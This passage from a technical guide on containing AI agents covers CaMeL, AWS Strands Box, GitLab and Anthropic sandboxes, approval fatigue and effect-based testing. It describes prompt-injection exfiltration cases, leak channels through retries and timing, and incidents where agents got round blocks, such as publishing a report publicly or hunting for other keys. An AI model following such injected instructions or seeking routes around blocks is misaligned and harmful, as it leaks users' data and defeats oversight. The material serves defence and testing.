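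The Rule of Two applies to a whole session, so a single email from a stranger restricts everything the assistant does afterwards. CaMeL, a design described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), instead tracks each piece of data separately. It extends Willison's earlier proposal for using two models, as he explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). A *privileged* model plans the work and never reads untrusted text, while a *quarantined* model reads that text but has no tools.

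Suppose a user asks the assistant to find a supplier's address in the latest email and confirm Tuesday's delivery.

1. The privileged model receives the request and a description of the tools, but not the email.
2. It writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

```
message = read_latest_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("supplier's address", message)
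send_email(to=address, text="Tuesday's delivery is confirmed.")
```

3. A special interpreter runs the program. It stores the email in the variable `message`, and the privileged model never sees what the variable contains.
4. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address.
5. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. Because `address` came from `message`, it inherits the same tags.
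6. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags on the arguments. It might allow a message to a known address and ask the user about any other.

The program fixes the control flow, which is the set of tools that can run and their order. An injected line in the email can't add an instruction to forward the client list, because the model that writes the program never reads the email. The injected line can still affect the data, for example by making the quarantined model return the attacker's address. Willison's original two-model design had no defence against this, so Debenedetti and colleagues added the tags and policies to address it. The assistant as a whole still has all three of Meta's properties, but no model in it both reads untrusted text and chooses tools.

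### What the separation costs

CaMeL has trouble with requests such as "do what Dana asks in her email", because the privileged model must write the plan before any model has read the email. Estimates of how many tasks this prevents it from completing vary widely. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites a completion rate of 67% on AgentDojo, a public set of 97 tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. However, none of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded.

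Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, measured the effect of CaMeL's policies alone by running AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times each with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with its policies off and 18 with them on. Garby and colleagues also built a competing system, and *SecureClaw* had to adapt CaMeL to fit the test, so both results may understate CaMeL's performance.

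In the GPT-5.2 runs that finished, CaMeL blocked every attack with its policies on and let through only 1 of 240 without them. On these results alone, the policies hardly seem worthwhile. The separation was usually enough because, in about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call or file that the plan would normally never contain.

In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), planted text disguised as ordinary data succeeded in 49.1% of cases against an undefended agent, 25.0% against CaMeL without policies, 23.1% with normal policies and 0% with strict ones. CaMeL's separation of plan from data prevents an outsider from changing the assistant's plan, but it may take strict policies to prevent them from changing the values the plan uses.

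Garby and colleagues recover some of the lost tasks by allowing exceptions in the plan. The planning model can specify that it will use a particular piece of untrusted data in a sensitive action, and it does this before the agent reads anything from outside, so an attacker can't add an exception later. Their agent completed 36 of the 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, and across three models it resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. Both failures came from a task in which the user tells the agent to make whatever payment a file specifies, and the attacker replaces the file. Garby and colleagues consider this beyond what information-flow rules can solve. A rule that stopped the agent from acting on the file would also stop it from doing what the user asked.

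### The routes CaMeL leaves open

CaMeL's policies depend on accurate tags, and Garby and colleagues found ways to leak a secret that the tags miss. For example, a program might set a variable to "rich" and change it to "poor" only if the customer's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, so the interpreter never tags the variable as secret, even though its value reveals that the balance is high. The strict version of CaMeL tries to account for such indirect flows.

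Information can also leak outside the interpreter. When a plan fails, CaMeL tries again, and the code that handles retries doesn't track information flow. Whether a policy blocked the last attempt can depend on a secret, so each retry may reveal about one bit. A single bit is harmless, but about 64 retries would be enough to reveal an 8-character password. Lampson's less demanding remedy also applies here, since a cap of 10 retries would limit the leak to roughly 10 bits.

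Tallam and Miller note that information can also leak through timing, error messages and the number of times a loop runs. For example, if a secret number determines how many harmless requests a program sends, anyone who counts the requests learns the number. They suggest capping such loops or combining the requests into one.

Garby and colleagues wrote a replacement interpreter and used software to check a proof that secrets can't reach public outputs. The proof doesn't cover what an observer could learn from whether a run finishes. It still gives stronger assurance than a list of failed attacks, because it applies to every program the interpreter can run, including ones nobody has tested.

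CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents pass work to each other. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system in which a coordinating agent gets job applicants' details from a database agent and passes a summary to a notification agent. All three agents used CaMeL. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database, and the first two agents correctly treated it as data. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction from its user. The notification agent therefore sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

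Their remedy is to send instructions and data between agents separately, with the tags attached to the data. In a larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with separate channels. The last improvement matters despite its size because an attacker who knows the design can aim at the weak point, as the notification example shows. Agents completed fewer tasks with separate channels, though the drop was generally smaller with more capable models.

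Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect, because the content of the screen determines where they click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to such agents, which then process 1.88 times as much text as usual. Some attacks that altered what appeared on a web page still got past the paper's strongest checks.

### Rules based on what the agent has already done

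A CaMeL policy checks one tool call and where its arguments came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaMeLoT* that such a policy can't easily express a rule about the whole session. They add a check that examines the plan before anything runs and rejects it if some path through it breaks a rule, for example by disconnecting a computer from the network before the security team has approved. This avoids wasting work on a plan that will fail, and the check gives the planning model an example of the violation that it can use to repair the plan. To keep the analysis manageable, the check treats a loop as if it could run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

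Strands Box, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) released in October 2026, instead enforces such rules while the agent works. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* describes it as an open-source preview for Macs with Apple's own processors. The agent runs in a sandbox built on Seatbelt, the macOS feature that Codex also uses. Its actions pass through one of four checkpoints:

- an interpreter for shell commands
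- an interpreter for Python code
- a broker for outside tool servers
- a gateway for network traffic

Each checkpoint sends requests to a policy engine, which blocks anything that no rule allows. All four checkpoints also write to a shared history, so the email company could block outbound web requests once the assistant has read a file from the client folder, whether it used a shell command or a Python script.

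An important limitation of Strands Box is that its history leaves out some reads. When an operator configures direct access to a file, the operating system handles every read of that file without involving the policy engine, so the history doesn't record it. If the company grants the client folder this way, the assistant can read every client's details and the engine will still act as if the assistant had read none. To prevent this, the company has to leave the folder off the direct access list, so that the agent can reach it only through the interpreters.

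Even with the folder set up correctly, the rule leaves some routes open. A rule that covers only web requests may not stop the assistant from sending client details through an outside tool server, so the company should also write a rule for the broker. If the model runs in the cloud, the gateway has to keep the connection to it open. The assistant might also copy the details into another file, and a later session that starts with an empty history would have no record that the file is sensitive.

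Restrictions based on the assistant's history can also block harmless requests. After the assistant has opened one client's file, it can't look up a train time on the web, even though the request would contain nothing private. CaMeL could allow that request because it tracks which values go into each request.

Strands Box can also limit how often an agent acts. In AWS's example, an agent may post to Slack three times in 10 minutes. If it tries a fourth time, the refusal includes the rule, so the agent can wait. This works well against an agent stuck in a loop, but it limits leaks only weakly. If each post holds 1,000 characters, three posts carry 24,000 bits in 600 seconds, or 40 bits per second. At that rate, an agent could send the 100-kilobyte client list in less than six hours to anyone outside the company who could read the channel.

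Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer, writes that the design has "more code it needs to trust" than some alternatives. The interpreters and the gateway are complex, and a flaw in one of them could let an agent bypass the policy. AWS wrote them in Rust, a language that prevents some common memory errors, and tested them extensively, but Brooker doesn't claim that this removes the risk. For a job that never needs the network, such as summarising client files, the company could use a sandbox with no network access and rely on much less code. The history rule is worth the added complexity when the assistant has to use both the web and the client files in one session.

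## Choosing a restriction and testing that it holds

The email company could remove a tool, close its network or track where client details go. It can choose between these in six steps:

1. Name the effect without mentioning a tool. "No client details reach outsiders" is a usable goal, but "no misuse of the send tool" already assumes the answer.
2. Decide which source of harm matters most: an accident, an outsider who hijacks the agent, or an agent that finishes its task by unintended means.
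3. List the routes to the effect, including saved files, other agents and tools that run on a supplier's servers.
4. Check whether the agent can still do its regular jobs with the whole class of routes closed. If it can, close the class.
5. If it can't, close the class anyway but list each exception with its owner and its limit.
6. Test the restriction, and test it again after every change.

The second step can shorten the rest. If accidents are the only concern and the agent has few other tools, removing one tool is often enough, and the company can go straight to testing. If strangers can write to the agent, the company should assume that someone will try every route on the list and others that aren't.

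### Exceptions with an owner and a limit

The owner of an exception is somebody who knows why the agent needs it and has the authority to withdraw it. The limit should say what the agent may do there, not just name the site. The email company's list might look like this:

| Exception | Owner | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar server | Office manager | Create events, but invite nobody from outside |
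| Replies to clients | Head of sales | Only to the person who wrote, after approval |
| Connection to the model | IT manager | Only through the company's own account |

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a leak from Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent for office work. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's key for Anthropic's service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's account. The network proxy allowed the upload because Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to function, so they were on the proxy's list of permitted destinations. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token.

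When its own staff use Codex, OpenAI lets it reach expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. A ready-made list is quicker to set up but much harder to supervise. GitLab runs coding agents in a sandbox that can reach only a few addresses by default, and one setting adds more than 100 domains for packages and development tools. They include general cloud storage from Amazon and Google, where an attacker can also open an account. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* warns that agents could use these domains to send data out. A company that needs Python packages would do better to add only the two or three domains that serve them.

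### What the restrictions cost

Removing a tool affects only the tasks that need it, while closing a class affects everything that depends on that class until somebody adds an exception. Closing a class can therefore block some work without improving safety. GitLab's sandbox used to block agents from writing to `/tmp`, the standard folder for temporary files, except in one subfolder. Agents habitually use `/tmp`, and when writes there failed, they copied code into the project folder instead. GitLab's *Allow `/tmp` writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow* calls such fallbacks fragile and says lifting the block poses no meaningful security risk. The sandbox now allows these writes.

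A check that judges each action will also refuse some harmless ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, when a model reviewed the agent's actions, a strict first check wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 6.6% of a set of 52 dangerous ones. Adding a slower second check of the calls the first one flagged cut wrong refusals to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. In a session with 500 calls, the second check reduces wrong refusals from about 42 to 2. Each usually leads to a single retry, because the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, the program stops and asks the user.

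Setting up a sandbox also takes work. Anthropic rates an operating-system sandbox as low in complexity, with very little slowdown, and a virtual machine as medium to high in complexity, with a large slowdown. Someone must then configure access to each new resource the agent needs. A virtual machine can also prevent the company's security software from monitoring the agent. When corporate customers asked why they couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork with their own tools, Anthropic could offer only logs that administrators retrieve afterwards.

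### Approvals that people give by habit

An operator can have a person approve each use of a route instead of closing it. This loses few tasks, but it protects the company only if the person reads the requests. The usually cited figure is that Claude Code's users accept 93% of requests. It comes from Anthropic's post on auto mode, which mentions it in passing and doesn't give the period or the number of requests. A later Anthropic post on containment attributes the figure to Anthropic's usage data, and another from August 2026 gives 97%.

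Most requests are probably harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness. An experiment that Anthropic ran with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. Partway through a coding session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automatic reviewer in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

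Anthropic was comparing people with a product it sells. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, and developers may be more careful with their own files. Even so, the fall from 17% to 5% suggests that each extra request makes the next one less useful.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests, though they may often do so because the plan is poor rather than dangerous. An approval step probably works best when it is limited to a few serious actions, such as sending a quote to a client.

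Closing a whole class of actions can reduce the number of approval requests, because an agent inside a reliable boundary doesn't have to ask about each step. Claude Code's sandbox reduced requests by 84%. Fewer requests also make people less likely to turn the protection off, which matters because a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks.

### The arguments for each kind of restriction

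A narrow restriction is quick to apply, disrupts little work and is easy to reverse. One agent at Anthropic misread an instruction and deleted branches, which are separate lines of work, from a shared code server. In a few minutes, an administrator could withdraw the agent's permission to delete branches. Hardly any tasks would fail, and if some did, the administrator could restore the permission the same day. Building a sandbox might take a week, and the agent could delete more branches in the meantime.

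A quick repair, such as removing a single tool, tends to become permanent. Once the incidents stop, people have little reason to look for the remaining routes to the same action, and a new model or tool may start using them. The company can reduce this risk by giving the restriction an end date, by which someone must either close the whole class of action or confirm that accidents are still the only concern.

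Closing a whole class of actions works whatever the agent's reason for acting. In an exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine set-up instructions. One step was to read the colleague's cloud login details and send them to an outside address. Claude did this in 24 of 25 attempts. Checking whether the action matched the user's wishes would have found nothing wrong, because the instruction came from the user, but closing the network would have blocked the transfer.

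Closing a whole class of actions makes the restriction depend on one complicated component, which may also fail. Anthropic found that standard parts such as virtual machines were dependable across its products, but a proxy it had written itself let data out. This is a good reason to use well-tested parts and allow few exceptions, but not to leave the other routes open. Closure also prevents agents from doing some tasks, which is a stronger objection because for some jobs that loss outweighs the benefit.

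### A coding agent that needs packages

Suppose a company wants to keep a coding agent from leaking its private code. The agent needs software packages, and the company is considering three ways to supply them:

- an open network
- a live proxy, which fetches packages from a public registry when the agent requests them
- packages installed before the agent starts, with no network afterwards

All the numbers in this example are invented. The agent receives 200 tasks a month. Of these, 150 need only packages that the project already uses, 40 need a new package, and 10 need something else from the web, such as a data file. For the third option, the company also installs a set of common packages, which covers 25 of the 40 tasks that need a new package. Each task the agent can't finish takes a developer an hour, at a cost of $80.

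| | Open network | Live proxy | Installed beforehand, no network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks lost per month | 0 | 10 | 25 |
| Hours of upkeep per month | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Monthly cost | $0 | $1,200 | $2,800 |
| Main routes left | Almost any request to any address | Names of requested packages, flaws in the proxy | Files that other software runs later, tools outside the sandbox |

If a leak would cost $400,000, the proxy is worth its $1,200 a month when it lowers the monthly chance of a leak by more than 0.3 percentage points (1,200 / 400,000). Moving from the proxy to no network costs another $1,600 a month, which is worthwhile if it lowers the chance by more than a further 0.4 points.

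The company can't measure such small probabilities, but it can look at which routes its money would close. The proxy closes nearly all the direct routes, so it is probably worth $1,200 for an agent that reads text from outside. Spending another $1,600 mostly removes the need to trust the proxy, and OpenAI's agents escaped through that kind of service. A company with a few short sessions a week might reasonably stop at the proxy. A company that runs thousands of sessions with a very capable model should pay for the third option.

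The third option also gets cheaper if a missing package delays a task instead of ending it. Suppose the agent reports which package it needs, and somebody spends half an hour checking it, installing it and restarting the task. The 15 tasks with missing packages then take up 7.5 hours instead of 15. The monthly cost falls to $2,200, and the required reduction in risk falls from 0.4 to 0.25 points. The cloud version of Codex already separates set-up from the agent's work. According to OpenAI, set-up can use the network, but the agent then works offline unless the user enables access.

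The set-up phase needs its own protection, because it still has the network access that the agent has lost. GitLab's *Dependency Firewall* (2026) reports that in June 2026 GitLab's researchers found five malicious Python packages that steal login details as soon as they are installed. In GitLab's product, the set-up script runs outside the sandbox, where it can read the access tokens of whoever started the agent. GitLab warns that anyone who can edit the project's agent settings can influence what runs in another user's session. The company should therefore install only package versions that somebody has checked, and review changes to the set-up script as carefully as changes to its product.

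The company can replace some of the invented numbers with real ones before it blocks anything. GitLab's package firewall, now in early access, has a warning mode that records what a rule would have stopped but lets the work continue. A few weeks of these records would show how many tasks a package rule would affect.

### Testing by effect

A setting shows what somebody intended, and an error message shows only that one attempt failed. To find out whether the restriction works, the company has to try to cause the effect and then look for it where it would appear. For the coding agent, that means the following:

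1. Put a file containing a unique random string, but no real secrets, among the private code.
2. Set up a server outside the sandbox, at an address the agent isn't allowed to contact, and record every connection to it and every lookup of its name.
3. Contact the server with the restriction off, to confirm that the recording works.
4. Turn the restriction on. From inside the agent's environment, with the agent's own login, try to send the string by every route on the list.
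5. Check the server's records, and search for the string in any other place an outsider could read, such as a public code page.
6. Try the permitted actions as well, such as installing an approved package.

Without the third step, an empty record could just mean that the server was broken. The sixth step finds rules that block too much. To test a restriction on deletion, the company would instead check whether the marked file still exists and is unchanged. For the email assistant, the company could use a mailbox that nobody should be able to write to.

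GitLab recommends a similar test because its network rules are easy to get wrong. A project's list of allowed domains adds to the administrator's list in one mode and has no effect in another, so a developer who reads only the project's file can't tell what the agent can reach.

ControlPlane's *sandbox-probe* automates part of this work. It runs inside a sandbox and reports which computer resources it can access. Its fast option skips some folders, so it may miss open connections in them. The tool doesn't guard against an agent altering the report, so a person should run it where possible. The report can't show everything an allowed service could do for the agent, so the company still needs its own list of routes. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* explains that benchmarks of sandbox escape also judge success by effect, such as whether an agent has retrieved a protected file from outside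 its container.

### Testing the agent with blocked tasks

Testing each route shows what the agent can do, but the company also needs to know what it does when it can't finish a task. The company can test this by recreating two incidents at Anthropic. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In the other, an agent got a login error and started searching configuration files for other keys. The tests need only a drive that rejects uploads and an expired login. The company can also leave a fake key where the agent might look, and set an alert for any attempt to use it.

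The agent passes if the effect doesn't occur and it either reports the problem or finishes in a permitted way. To estimate *s*, the company should also count attempts to use other routes, including blocked attempts. Detecting a rare failure takes many runs.

A new model, tool, login, exception or product update can change the results. GitLab, for example, made its sandbox generally available in version 18.8, then added network rules for projects in 18.10 and controls for whole groups in 18.11. The route tests don't need a model, so a simple script can run them every night. Tests with the agent take longer and cost more, so the company might repeat them only when it changes the model, its instructions or its tools.

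### When the sandbox doesn't start

A restriction can pass every test and still not be in place when the agent runs. GitLab's sandbox needs permission to create namespaces and a particular program in the agent's container image (the package of software the job starts from). If either is missing, the agent by default runs without the sandbox and can contact anything its host machine can reach. The job log contains a warning, but if the work finishes normally, nobody has a reason to read the log.

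GitLab 19.6 added a setting called "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable", which makes the job fail instead. An administrator can turn it on for a whole group, and individual projects can't turn it off. However, the setting only checks that a command with the sandbox's name exists. A project that supplies its own image or set-up script controls which program has that name, so GitLab says the setting can't guarantee isolation for those projects. GitLab also recommends limiting outbound traffic where the jobs run, for example with a firewall on the host, which works whether or not the sandbox starts.

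The company can test this by starting the agent from an image without the sandbox program and trying to contact the recording server. It should repeat the test with the program present but without permission to create namespaces. In both cases, either the job should fail or the firewall should block the connection.

The restriction also has to take effect early enough. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before Claude Code's user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, Claude Code ran a command from a downloaded project's settings file before asking whether the user trusted the folder. To test an agent for this problem, a tester could put a harmless command in the settings file that creates a marked file, then check whether that file exists before answering the trust prompt.

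If an agent refuses to run without protection, one missing program can stop everybody's work. Anthropic's Cowork at first ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine and became unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent outside the machine but kept running the agent's code inside it, so Claude can now explain the error and help fix it. GitLab is stricter about its separate rules on tools. If the service that looks up those rules keeps failing, the agent receives no tools, according to GitLab's *Agent tool governance*.

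### Scoring how hard a restriction is to bypass

*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, an open project from March 2026, lets operators compare products before testing them. It divides a sandbox into seven layers and scores the strength of each from 0 to 4: isolation from the host, resource limits, files, network, login details, control of actions, and records of what the agent did. The network examples below come from the project's scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*.

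| Score | Level | Meaning | Network example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing enforces a limit | Full access |
| 1 | Cooperative | The program in the sandbox can ignore or undo the limit | Proxy settings that a program can ignore |
| 2 | Software | A separate program enforces the limit, and only the operator can change it | A proxy that all traffic has to pass through |
| 3 | Kernel | The operating system enforces the limit, and nobody can loosen it during the session | A filter in the kernel |
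| 4 | Structural | The resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox | No network device |

A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how fine the control is. A sandbox with no network device gets 4 for strength but 1 for fineness, because its network is off. A proxy that can allow downloads and refuse uploads gets 3 for fineness. Lists of blocked commands get 1 for strength, since an agent can do the same thing with another command.

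The layers need separate scores because one can be strong while another is nearly useless. E2B, a cloud sandbox, scores 4 for isolation from the host but 1 for protecting login details, which the agent can read. The taxonomy therefore suggests combining products and taking the higher score in each layer, but this can be misleading if the products cover different routes. If one product controls the shell's network access at level 3 and another controls the browser's at level 1, the combined score is 3, but the agent can still reach the network through the browser. When the aim is to close a whole class of action, the relevant score is the lowest among the routes.

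A strength score also doesn't reflect exceptions. A kernel filter scores 3 even if it allows traffic to a package service that can reach the whole internet.

Some of the scores are open to dispute. The guide allows a score of at most 1 for any layer with an escape hatch. The taxonomy gives Claude Code a 3 for isolation, although Anthropic says a malicious prompt or a careless approval can make it run a command outside its sandbox. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, praises the scale but notes that nearly all the scores came from documentation rather than hands-on testing. The guide calls such scores preliminary and recommends testing any claim of 3 or higher on the running sandbox.
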